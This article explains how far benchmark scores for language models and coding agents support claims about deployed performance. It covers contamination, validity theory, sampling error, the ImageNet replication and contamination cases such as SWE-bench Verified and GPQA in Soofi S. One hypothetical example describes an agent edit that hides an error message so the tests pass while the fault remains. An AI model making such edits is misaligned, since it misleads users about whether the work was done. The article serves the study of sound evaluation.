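# Inferring deployed capability from benchmark scores under contamination

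## From a benchmark score to a claim about performance in use

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, called items, with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. The score is usually the share of items a system gets right. GSM8K, for instance, is a benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the ability GSM8K is meant to measure (multi-step mathematical reasoning) from the task that stands in for it (short answers to word problems) and from the metric (whether an answer exactly matches the stored one).

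People read scores on benchmarks such as GSM8K to learn how an AI system will do on tasks that nobody has tested it on. A system's deployed capability is how well it does the tasks its users bring to it, when set up the way they actually use it. A benchmark score is evidence about deployed capability, but the strength of that evidence depends on facts the score does not include.

### Training, and how test material gets into it

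Developers usually train a language model, a program that predicts text, in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developers want, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check grades the attempts, and training makes the well-graded behaviour more likely.

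Benchmark items can enter at any of these stages. Many benchmarks are public, and people copy their items into papers, tutorials and forum posts, which are then collected by the programs that gather pretraining text. Fine-tuning data often comes from contractors or other models, and either may reproduce a known test question, reworded or not. Reinforcement learning needs many tasks with answers that a computer can check. Benchmarks consist of such tasks, so a developer looking for practice tasks may draw on the same exams or software projects that a benchmark was built from.

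Contamination is a system's access, in training or during the test, to benchmark material or its equivalent that it would not have for a new task. Not all contamination involves a copied item. Bean and colleagues expect it even when developers act in good faith. They also describe a slower route, in which developers keep the techniques that raise scores on a popular benchmark, and over the years the whole field's methods come to fit that test.

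A model's training cutoff is the date after which no data entered its training, so an item first written after the cutoff cannot itself have been in the training data. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A coding agent is a model in a scaffold that lets it open and edit files and run programs.

### The inference and its five premises

Suppose a coding agent passes 400 of the 500 items in a benchmark, a score of 80%. Each item is a bug report from an open-source software project, together with the project's code from before anyone fixed the bug. The agent edits the code, and automatic tests then check whether the bug is gone. A software firm concludes from the score that the agent will resolve about 80% of the bug reports that the firm's own staff and customers file.

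The conclusion does not follow from the score alone. It needs five premises:

1. Scoring premise: the agent solved the items marked correct and did not solve the items marked wrong.
2. No-exposure premise: the agent earned its score by means that it would also have on new tasks.
3. Sampling premise: the 500 items represent a wider set of tasks of the same kind.
4. Deployment-match premise: the firm's tickets belong to that wider set, or differ from it in known ways.
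5. Same-system premise: the system that the firm will use is the system that the testers ran.

Any one of these can be false while the other four are true. Some invented numbers show what happens then.

The tests that judge a fix can miss faults. Suppose that in 60 of the 400 passes, the agent's edit hides the error message but leaves the fault in place, and no test catches it. The agent then solved only 340 items, or 68%, and the firm should expect that rate. Tests can also reject sound fixes. For example, a test that accepts only one wording of a message will fail sound fixes that word it differently, which lowers the score below what the agent achieved.

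Now suppose the tests are sound, but the agent's training data contains 100 of the 500 bug reports, along with the fixes that human programmers wrote. The agent reproduces all 100 fixes and resolves 300 of the other 400 bugs. It scores 80% again, but it resolves only 75% of the bugs it hasn't seen before. If it would also have resolved 75% of the 100 exposed bugs without seeing their fixes, the exposure effect (the score a system got minus the score it would have got without the exposure) is five percentage points. This exposure won't help the agent with the firm's tickets, because nobody has fixed them yet.

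A failure of the sampling premise is harder to notice, because every item may be genuine and every mark correct. Benchmark authors have reason to prefer bug reports with a clear description and a short fix, which are easier to check. Suppose a third of the bugs in these projects are of this kind, and all 500 items come from that third. If the agent resolves 80% of these bugs but only 50% of the rest, it will score 80% on the benchmark and resolve 60% of all the projects' bugs. Its rate on the firm's tickets will also be about 60% if they resemble the projects' bugs as a whole. Bean and colleagues give a real example from mathematics. AIME, an American school competition, bans calculators, so its authors choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from AIME questions is therefore a poor guide to how a model will do on problems with larger numbers, which are hard for language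 models.

For the deployment-match premise, suppose that the 500 items fairly represent bugs in Python programs, but the firm writes in Go. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool that takes a plain description of a use and retrieves matching items from more than 20 benchmark suites. Changing the description from "programming in Python" to "programming in Go" sharply reduced the number of available items. A general "coding" score may therefore be a Python score. The 80% still holds for Python bugs, but the firm has no figure for its own tickets unless it knows how the agent's success rate differs between the two languages. More generally, the firm has to choose a reference class, which is the set of past cases whose success rate it will apply to new ones.

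Even if a firm's tickets match the benchmark perfectly, the system it uses may differ from the one tested. For example, the testers might have let the agent try each bug five times and submitted its best attempt, while the firm's licence covers one attempt per ticket, and single attempts succeed 65% of the time. The vendor might also move the product to a cheaper model without changing the product's name.

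Even with any of these failures, the firm's rate could still be 80%, because its tickets might happen to be easier than the benchmark by just enough to make up the loss. But the firm no longer has a reason to believe the figure. It can check some of the premises, since it knows its own tickets and setup, and anyone with the items can examine the tests and ask how the bugs were chosen. But searching the training data for those bugs usually takes the developer's cooperation, so the no-exposure premise is the hardest of the five for an outsider to verify.

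### Where this way of checking a test comes from

Psychologists and educational testers worked on this problem for decades before there were language models. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* reports that in the first half of the twentieth century, theorists treated validity as a fixed property of a test and measured it by checking whether the test's scores agreed with other measures. This method requires a trusted outside measure, which didn't exist for many of the things psychologists wanted to test.

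Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what a publisher should investigate before releasing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, by committee members Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explains the committee's main innovation. It begins with kinds of validation that people already understood. In criterion validation, the tester correlates test scores with the outcome of interest. For example, an employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something he does care about. In content validation, the tester defines a universe of items and shows that the test is a sample of it. Construct validation is for qualities that neither a criterion nor a universe of items adequately defines. Cronbach and Meehl use "construct" to mean an attribute that the tester postulates in people and assumes to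 be reflected in test performance.

"Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses as its main example a measure, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support using X to predict sweaty palms. Claiming that X measures "anxiety proneness" requires more evidence, because X might measure something else, such as academic aspiration. In the example, the added evidence includes a correlation of 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and negligible correlations with social class and vocational aim.

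The software firm could follow the employer's approach and run the agent on a few hundred tickets that its staff have already closed, counting how many it resolves. Readers of benchmarks who skip this step tend to reason through a construct, such as coding ability. They take a score of 80% to mean that the agent is good at coding, and conclude that it will be good at their own coding tasks. Cronbach and Meehl saw why such reasoning is hard to avoid. A counsellor has to forecast behaviour in situations for which nobody has measured the test's correlation with the outcome, and so must rely on some general attribute.

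We need evidence for that attribute, though, and one check is whether two tests of the same construct agree. Diddee and colleagues report that models ranked at the top on a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Hinduism could fall nearly to the bottom on passage-completion items about the same religion. As Cronbach and Meehl pointed out, such a disagreement alone cannot show whether the fault lies in one test, in the other or in the idea that a single ability underlies both.

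By the late 1980s Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service was arguing that the separate kinds of validity were parts of one concept. Messick (1995), *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, restated this view and held that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and the actions people base on them, not to the test itself. Scores depend on the respondents and the setting as well as the items. Messick named two ways an interpretation can go wrong. A test can be too narrow and leave out part of what it should cover, as an all-Python test of "coding" does. Or something irrelevant can affect the scores. Extraneous difficulty lowers them, as when a history test demands unusually good reading. Extraneous easiness raises them, as when a musician is given a well-rehearsed piece in a sight-reading exercise. The performance may be excellent, but the mark overstates the musician's sight-reading,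 in the same way that contamination makes a benchmark score overstate a model's capability.

He also warned that people will argue over what counts as irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, yet it is part of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers had adopted as a goal. The same argument arises over training data. If an agent has learned the manual of a popular software library, it will have that knowledge when it works on the firm's tickets too, so the no-exposure premise still holds. But if it has learned the fix for item 212, it can use that fix on item 212 and hardly anywhere else. Reasonable people could disagree about much of the material between these two cases, such as discussions of similar bugs in the same project.

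The unified view was hard for testers to apply because almost any study could bear on validity. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the professional standards of the time recommended more evidence over less without indicating which evidence to collect, and that testers would naturally gather whatever was easiest. He proposed writing out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion, which he called the interpretive argument, and then looking for evidence on its most doubtful assumptions. The case for believing the interpretive argument is called the validity argument.

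Kane analyzed an algebra test that a college uses to place students. Those who score at or above a cutoff take calculus, and the others take a remedial algebra course first. The college assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the required algebra reliably and without much systematic error, and that the cutoff is in the right place. It also assumes, usually without saying so, that the remedial course teaches what the weaker students lack and that the stronger students would gain little from it. If the remedial course is useless, the placement system is useless too, even if the test is accurate. Kane thought that hidden assumptions like these were more dangerous than errors of logic, which are easier to spot and fix.

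The five premises are an interpretive argument for the firm's conclusion. The sampling premise covers what Kane calls generalization, from the observations made to a wider universe of similar ones. The deployment-match premise covers extrapolation, to behaviour that differs from the test in ways that may matter. Kane saw no sharp line between the two, because testers rarely draw a random sample from the universe they have in mind. In his example, contamination would fall under the college's assumption about systematic error. The example has no counterpart to the same-system premise and doesn't need one, because the student who takes the algebra test is the same one who takes calculus. A firm needs the premise because the system it deploys may differ from the one that was tested.

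The same score can support one conclusion but not another. The agent's 80% might be good evidence that it handles small Python bugs better than last year's version did, but poor evidence of how well it would handle tickets at a firm that writes Go. Whether the benchmark is valid therefore depends on the conclusion being drawn from it.

### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues carried out the largest check, in this literature's own terms, of how often the people who build language-model benchmarks supply the evidence that such an argument needs. They started from 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, a language model screened out all but 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially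 changed an old one. The reviewers answered a fixed list of questions about each paper. Two reviewers answered independently for a random 46 papers, so readers can use their agreement to judge which findings are reliable.

Some of the review's findings are unreliable because the reviewers often disagreed. They found that 78.2% of the papers define what they set out to measure, but paired reviewers agreed on this question only 53.7% of the time, and two coin tosses would agree 50% of the time. The 78.2% figure is therefore very weak evidence. Agreement was also poor on how benchmark items were selected. The reviewers recorded 17.1% of benchmarks as using any random sampling and 12.3% as relying wholly on whatever data was at hand. Random sampling is probably uncommon, but the exact shares deserve no weight.

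Only 16.0% of the papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when they compare results. On a 500-item benchmark, random variation in which items are included can move a score of 80% by about 3.5 points in either direction, so without such estimates a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead is more than chance.

Benchmarks often reuse earlier material, though Bean and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how often. In their results, 42.6% of benchmarks take data from existing benchmarks, and 38.2% use human exams and other earlier sources. Their recommendations give 38.2% for benchmarks and exams combined, but if the first figure is right, the combined share must be at least 42.6%. Reuse matters for the no-exposure premise because recycled questions have usually been public for longer and have had more chances to enter pretraining data. Writing new questions does not give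 lasting protection either. GSM8K consists of newly written problems, and Bean and colleagues still think contamination has probably helped raise its scores over time.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it stops at 2024. Just over half the papers (53.4%) present some evidence of construct validity, but the review records only what authors wrote, so a benchmark may be good even if its paper doesn't defend it.

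Reviewers judged that a paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition 435 times and that they did not 18 times, and paired reviewers agreed on this question in 93% of cases. Benchmark authors, then, mostly do not overstate what they measured. Readers have to infer performance in daily work for themselves, with little help from the papers. The reviewers classed 119 benchmarks as realistic in themselves, but found only 23 that compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, as one might compare a model's marks on medical exam questions with its usefulness to doctors in practice.

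## When results on tested items support conclusions about untested ones

A tester can estimate how a system will do on a large set of tasks by running it on some of them. This inference relies on the sampling premise, which statisticians understand very well in an ideal case. In that case, the tester defines a population, which is the full set of tasks the conclusion is about, and draws the test items from it at random, with every task equally likely to be chosen. The system has never been exposed to any of the items. The tester can then calculate how far the score is likely to be from the success rate on the whole population, without any theory of how the system works.

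### Sampling error

Count each item as 1 if the system gets it right and 0 if it doesn't. If the system's success rate on the population is p, the result on one randomly drawn item has variance p(1−p). The score is the average of n such results, and averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the true rate, is the square root of that:

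$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the coding agent that passed 80% of 500 bug reports, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score will contain the true rate for about 95% of samples. Here the range is 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving its width would take four times as many items.

For rare events, the formula gives a margin of error that is large relative to the rate itself. Suppose a better agent passes 490 of the 500 items. Its failure rate is 2%, with a range from 0.8% to 3.2%, so a firm can't tell whether to expect 8 failures per thousand tasks or 32. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University state that when p is small, the standard error as a fraction of p is about 1/√(np), which grows as p shrinks.

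### Errors that the interval does not cover

The interval accounts only for chance variation in a random sample, and benchmark authors seldom choose items at random. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes them as picking items that span a range of difficulty, have a clear answer and are easy to verify. It treats a score as the sum of the system's true quality, a systematic bias and random noise. Better items can reduce the noise, but adding more items chosen in the same way does not change the bias. In the earlier example, all 500 bug reports had clear descriptions and short fixes. The agent's true rate was 60%, well below the interval of 76.5% to 83.5%, and using 5,000 reports of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

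Similar items cause a different error, because the formula treats all items as independent. Suppose the 500 reports come from 50 projects, ten from each. Bugs in one project share its code and conventions, so an agent that can handle one will probably handle others. If results within a project have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. For a conclusion about projects in general, the 500 items then provide as much information as about 180 independent ones, and the range widens from ±3.5 points to ±5.9.

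An average over several kinds of item also depends on the proportion of each kind. If two thirds of the items are bugs in web applications and the rest are bugs in numerical code, an agent could score 80% by resolving 95% of the web bugs and 50% of the numerical ones. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) proposes a measure called Harmony to detect such uneven performance. The method clusters a benchmark's items by meaning and measures how even a model's results are across the clusters. A low value suggests that the overall score hides strengths and weaknesses.

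Developers can also make a test less reliable by using it repeatedly. The standard error formula assumes that nobody used the test items to choose the system. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) explains that this assumption fails once a team changes its model in response to a score on the same test data, and that the team's public score can then keep improving while the model's true performance does not. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of an agent that would each resolve 80% of the population, tests them on the same 500 items and publishes the best score. If their chance errors were independent, the best score would average about 83.3%. Versions of one agent tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual inflation would be smaller, but it would occur without any item entering the training data.

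### The ImageNet replication

By 2019, computer vision researchers had been reusing the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets in this way for almost a decade. Both are collections of photographs, and a program has to name what each photograph shows. If the reuse had tuned programs to those particular photographs, the programs should have done worse on new ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this by building new test sets in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

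Recht and colleagues copied the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they gathered candidate images from Flickr, the photo-sharing site the original team had used, and kept to photographs uploaded in a similar period. They showed grids of 48 images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to select the ones that belonged to a named class. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency, and a high value usually means the image is easy to recognise. The researchers included some of the original images in the grids to measure their selection frequencies, then chose ten new images per class with a similar distribution of frequencies, 10,000 in all. For CIFAR-10, they made a set of 2,000 images, with two graduate students taking the role of the original labellers.

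Every model tested did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best model on the original ImageNet test went from 83% to 72%, while AlexNet, the oldest neural network with listed results, went from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order of the models hardly changed. Stronger models also lost slightly less, so each point of improvement on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding gain was 1.7 points.

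Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the lower scores on the new images. Sampling error was too small to explain the drop, since with 10,000 images it is at most one point each way. If models had adapted to the old test set, later models should have shown shrinking gains on the new images, because they had more opportunity to fit the old ones. Their gains grew. Recht and colleagues conceded that adaptation might have lowered every model's score by about the same amount, which they couldn't rule out from their data. They favoured the third explanation, that the new images were slightly harder because of small differences in how people had labelled and filtered them.

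Their best evidence came from two alternative test sets drawn from the same Flickr pool. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test for a set of the ten most frequently selected images in each class, 3.2 points lower for a set of images with a selection frequency of at least 70%, and 11.8 points lower for the matched set. All three sets contained correctly labelled photographs, and a reasonable team could have published any of them as the new ImageNet test.

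Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason why the matched images were harder. Recht and colleagues had estimated each image's selection frequency from about ten workers, so the estimates were noisy. The Flickr pool probably contained more hard-to-recognise images than ImageNet, which had already been filtered, so a high estimate for a Flickr image was more likely to be due to luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins with a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few fair ones will show ten heads and look like a perfect match.

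*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* examines why models scored 11.7 points lower on ImageNet-v2, a replication of the ImageNet test set, than on the original. The two sets were supposed to match on selection frequency, the share of workers who judge that an image fits its label. But with 40 workers rating each image, the average was 85.2% for the original and 80.7% for the replication. After correcting for this bias, the paper estimates that only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the drop remain unexplained, so adaptation to the old test can account for a few points at most. On this estimate, the other eight points came from a sampling mistake by a careful team trying to reproduce a documented population. Those eight points are eight times the margin of sampling error for 10,000 images.

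### Levels and rankings

A firm might use benchmark scores to predict a level, such as an agent resolving 80% of its tickets, or only a ranking, such as which of two agents will resolve more. The ImageNet result suggests that a predicted ranking can be correct even when sampling errors make the predicted levels badly wrong.

Recht and colleagues give a simple model of how that could happen, which they offer as plausible and not as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, and the classifier's chance of success depends only on the difference between the two. If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier with skill s has accuracy

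$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve into the share of the curve below it. Take σ = 1 and two classifiers that score 80% and 70% when μ is 0. If the new images are harder, with μ at 0.5, the scores fall to about 69% and 57%. Both levels are wrong by more than ten points, the order is the same, and the gap has widened slightly, as it did in the experiment. The order has to survive in this model, because a classifier with more skill does better on every image. That need not be true of real systems. If one agent is better at web code and another at numerical code, a change in the mix of items can reverse their order.

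Comparing two systems on the same items also reduces sampling error. Suppose two agents score 80% and 78% on the same 500 bug reports, with 30 bugs that only the first resolves and 20 that only the second does. The standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, against 2.6 if each had been tested on its own random sample. A two-point lead could still be due to chance. The top of the ImageNet ranking was similarly uncertain. The model originally ranked first, with 82.9%, came third on the new test, and one originally ranked fourth, with 82.5%, came first, though both scored 72.2% on the new test to the nearest tenth.

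How far apart the systems were to begin with therefore matters. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* warns that models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test, so benchmarks that cover a long period will seem to agree. People choosing a product, however, usually compare recent models with similar scores. Even the ranking of the leading systems means little on a saturated test, where their scores have bunched together. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

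Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, has made the most general case for trusting rankings over levels in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) and an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He writes in the essay that accuracy figures fail to replicate even between similar datasets, while rankings replicate surprisingly well, which makes rankings the "primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Part of his evidence is *ImageNot* (2024), a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but differs drastically in other ways. When researchers trained and tested the main network designs of the ImageNet years on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. But the experiment compared designs trained afresh on the new data, so it gives a firm buying a finished system only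 indirect evidence about that system.

Hardt does not extend his confidence to language models. The ImageNet-era designs learned from the same training set, whereas each language model learns from its own huge collection of web text, and an evaluator doesn't know how much of it resembles the test. A worse model may score higher simply because its training prepared it better for the test. He adds that many current leaderboards combine scores from many tasks into one ranking, and that adding weak models to one can change the order of the strongest. Quanta Magazine reported in its introduction to an October 2026 interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, that he believes benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

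His group's figures support the worry about language models. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026) compares 61 models on 24 benchmarks using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so, ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed about which of two models was better about a quarter of the time.

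Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose to equalize preparation by giving every model the same fine-tuning on material for the benchmark before testing it. They report that this brings the rankings into better agreement. As they acknowledge, it ranks models by their potential after tuning. Such a ranking is useful to a firm that will fine-tune a model on its own tickets, but it may not apply if the firm will use the model as sold.

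Other evidence for language models is more favourable to rankings. Paul reports in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* that rankings within groups of comparable models held up across 264,761 paraphrased questions, with τ above 0.9. The order of the models also stayed the same between SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, and its successor SWE-bench Pro, even though the top score fell from 93.9% to 77.8%. Paraphrasing preserves what a question asks, so rankings are more likely to agree across paraphrases than across 24 different benchmarks. A ranking of language models therefore seems fairly reliable for close variants of the tested items, but much less reliable for another test of a similar skill.

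### One test, different systems

Hardt's crammed exam also raises a doubt about levels, since the same score may mean different things for systems prepared in different ways. Schmon argues more generally in *Measuring the Ruler* (2026) that a benchmark supports a conclusion about a capability such as reasoning only when someone has validated the benchmark and the system as a pair. The same benchmark can therefore support different conclusions about systems that developers trained and tuned differently.

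Suppose a licensing board for pharmacists follows thousands of candidates and finds that those who score above 85% on its written exam make few dispensing errors in their first year. No question tests whether a candidate would notice an adult's weight on a child's prescription. The exam can omit this because nearly everyone who has learned enough pharmacology to pass has also worked in a pharmacy and picked up that habit. A language model that learned pharmacology from textbooks could score 95% and lack the habit entirely. The board's study is sound evidence about people who trained as pharmacists, but not about models, because it didn't include any.

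Random sampling would not fix this, but it would support a narrower conclusion. If the board drew its questions at random from a bank of 10,000 and the model had seen none of them, the model's 95% would be a good estimate of its score on the rest of the bank. The standard error formula works for any test-taker, but whether the score predicts performance at the pharmacy counter depends on who or what took the exam. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) presents a framework for drawing a similar distinction about mathematics benchmarks, between the ability to solve test problems and a broader ability to reason.

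The CIFAR-10 replication provides some evidence for Schmon's claim. Recht and colleagues had people classify the original images and the new ones that were hardest for the models, and average human accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two sets. The models, however, scored between 3 and 15 points lower on the new test than on the original. Someone who had tried the new test only on people would have wrongly concluded that it was no harder.

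The claim is less radical than it appears, because Messick had already argued that scores depend on the respondents as well as the items. But it is hard to apply literally. If every new system needed its own validation against real work, evaluators would have to measure that work first and would then have little use for the benchmark. A workable alternative is for evaluators to validate a benchmark for a class of systems with similar training, and to treat a new system as a member of that class until there is reason to think its training differed. People will then disagree about how similar the training must be, and developers often don't publish the details that would settle the question.

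Schmon also treats saturation as evidence about how a test relates to the systems that take it, not just as a sign that the field needs harder tests. The paper's abstract gives GSM8K, MMLU (a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge) and HumanEval (a set of short programming tasks) as examples. Near-perfect scores could mean that the systems have the target capability or that they have found a way to pass without it. Evaluators can't tell which from saturation alone, but it gives them a reason to check whether an old validation still applies.

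He proposes that authors include a Validity Transfer Report in benchmark papers, a short statement of the relevant assumptions. For the pharmacy exam, authors might report that the evidence linking scores to safe dispensing comes from human trainees and assumes candidates have supervised experience, and that nobody has tested the link for language models. A hospital that reads this would know which study to ask for before relying on a model's score. The report would not itself validate anything, and its usefulness would depend on authors recognising their own assumptions, which Kane thought was the hard part.

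### Estimating capabilities from many benchmarks

Another response to a doubtful benchmark is to combine its results with those of others. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that although each mathematics benchmark has faults, combining many of them should improve the estimate of the underlying ability. The thesis compares three statistical methods for doing this, using results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmark scores.

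Psychologists have long used latent factor models to draw conclusions about untested items from results on tested ones. These models treat each score as the combined effect of a few unobserved abilities plus measurement error, and estimate the abilities from how scores rise and fall together. Language models' scores rise together mainly because of model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). A latent factor model does not include size as a variable, so the main "ability" it estimates mostly reflects the language model's size.

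Computer scientists start from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training. Observational scaling laws compress a table of benchmark scores into a few numbers per model and use them to predict results on other tasks. Kearns objects that the compression is built to account for all the variation in the scores, including measurement error. The resulting numbers fit the observed benchmarks too closely, and the main one is a proxy for model size.

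In Kearns's own method, the structured capabilities model, a model's size influences its capabilities, and its capabilities influence its scores, with room for error in each score. Two models of the same size can therefore have different estimated capabilities, and an unusual score on one task need not change the estimate much.

Kearns tested the estimates by comparing predictions for held-out subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a suite of difficult language and reasoning tasks. The structured model predicted them more accurately than the observational scaling laws did, and it fitted the data better than the latent factor models by measures that penalise needless complexity. Because these results only compare methods, they show that separating size from capability helps, but not that the predictions are accurate enough for a firm deciding whether to deploy a model. Subtasks from one suite also resemble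 each other more than they resemble the firm's work.

Accurate prediction from some benchmarks to another does not rule out an error that they all share. Averaging many scores reduces only their independent errors. Suppose a developer trains a model on a large collection of exam questions, which raises its score on each of ten benchmarks by eight points, and each score also has an independent error of about five points. Averaging the ten scores reduces the independent error to about 1.6 points but leaves the eight points unchanged. If an eleventh benchmark draws on the same exams, the training will raise that score by eight points too, so a prediction based on the other ten will still be accurate.

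The effect would be even harder to notice across many models. Models trained on the exam collection would do better on all eleven benchmarks than models that were not, and a statistical analysis based on correlations between scores would misidentify the difference as a capability. Adjusting for size wouldn't remove the effect, because models of the same size can have different training data. We should expect accurate predictions whether the models share a real ability or the benchmarks share a source of exposure. To tell which is the case, someone has to check the estimates against tasks that the shared source could not have supplied, such as tickets that a firm has never published.

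## What counts as contamination

The definition of contamination used so far covers access during both training and testing, but only access that a system would lack on a new task. Other definitions cover only training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) defines contamination as the presence in training data of benchmark examples, or of paraphrases, translations and discussions derived from them. This definition excludes cases where an agent finds an answer online during a test. It also doesn't distinguish material that would help on a new task from material that wouldn't, which makes it hard to separate contamination from learning. A language model learns nearly everything it can do from training text, so the fact that this text helped with a test is not by itself an objection to the score.

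### Copies of an item, its text or its answer

The clearest case is an exact copy of a test item and its answer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects. The bug was that Django, a framework for building websites, accepted usernames ending in a line break. OpenAI gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the item's ID and asked for the task text and the fix. The model returned details of both word for word, including the corrected pattern for valid usernames. Such a fix repairs the bug, so the scoring premise holds, but the no-exposure premise fails for that item.

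Knowledge tests leak in the same way. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French language models, points to a website with question-and-answer pairs from MMLU. The site's content is part of DCLM, a collection of web text that OLMo 2's developers used in pretraining.

An item's text can also enter training without the answer. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) compares exposure with and without answers by training copies of GPT-2-small, an early language model, from scratch. One copy's training corpus contains the text of every test item, which for MMLU includes the answer choices. Another copy's corpus adds the evaluation prompt and the correct answer after each text. The text alone doesn't show which choice is correct, so it threatens the no-exposure premise less. But a developer who has the questions can pay people or use another model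 to answer them, then train on those answers.

The reverse case, an answer without its question, is common in software. Once programmers fix a bug, the repaired code becomes part of the project, so a model trained on the current version of Django is trained on the repaired username check even if the bug report never enters the data. OpenAI points out that many developers train on the same projects that supplied SWE-bench's items. This also undermines the no-exposure premise, and a check that compares only questions will miss it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a fairly thorough check of 1,535 training tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The check compared each task's instructions with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. It left out the benchmarks' reference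 answers, so it would have missed a test item's solution inside a training task with different instructions.

A model can recall part of a project's code without recalling the solution to a test problem. OpenAI's examples of strong contamination include a response in which Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and a few lines of code from Astropy, a library for astronomers. The fix for the test problem deleted those lines, so they were still in the version of the file that every agent receives when it takes the test. The quotation shows that the model had learned the old file, but it could have produced the same lines without having seen the fix.

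### Rephrased and translated items: Soofi S and GPQA

Developers can expose a model to test items through training data that shares no sentences with them, as a German research consortium found for the GPQA benchmark in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GPQA* describes the benchmark as a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts. Experts from other fields got 34% right, even with full access to Google and more than half an hour per question. GPQA Diamond is a widely reported subset.

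*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) describes how test questions got into the training data of Soofi S, an open German-English model. The consortium that released the model also published this data. One dataset, QA-base, was meant to hold rephrased practice questions from the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training portion, but its publishers put the whole test on Hugging Face under the default label "train", and the consortium's software selected data by label. QA-base therefore included rephrased GPQA questions, among them Diamond questions, in English and machine-translated German. Outsiders noticed this when they read the published dataset, and the consortium confirmed it. An audit then found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, which the consortium had not used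 for its own evaluation.

The developers had tracked GPQA Diamond scores throughout the phase of training that included QA-base. The score rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, with no jump when the rephrased questions entered the training data. Over the same phase, HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and the science and technology part of MMLU by 9.0, so the rise on GPQA did not stand out. Nobody can show that exposure to the questions caused the whole rise, because the same phase also added large amounts of science and reasoning text, and the developers trained no comparison model without the GPQA questions. The scores had already influenced a published conclusion. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) originally credited the consortium's German-focused data with a 9.6-point gain on GPQA Diamond over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with the same architecture.

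Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores in both languages and recalculated the averages for every model in their comparison. Their software now checks each dataset against a list compiled from the original publications, which would have prevented the mistake. They also plan to search future training data for runs of words that match test items. That search might well have missed these questions, because a German translation would share hardly any runs of words with the English original. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrasing test items was enough to prevent string matching from detecting them.

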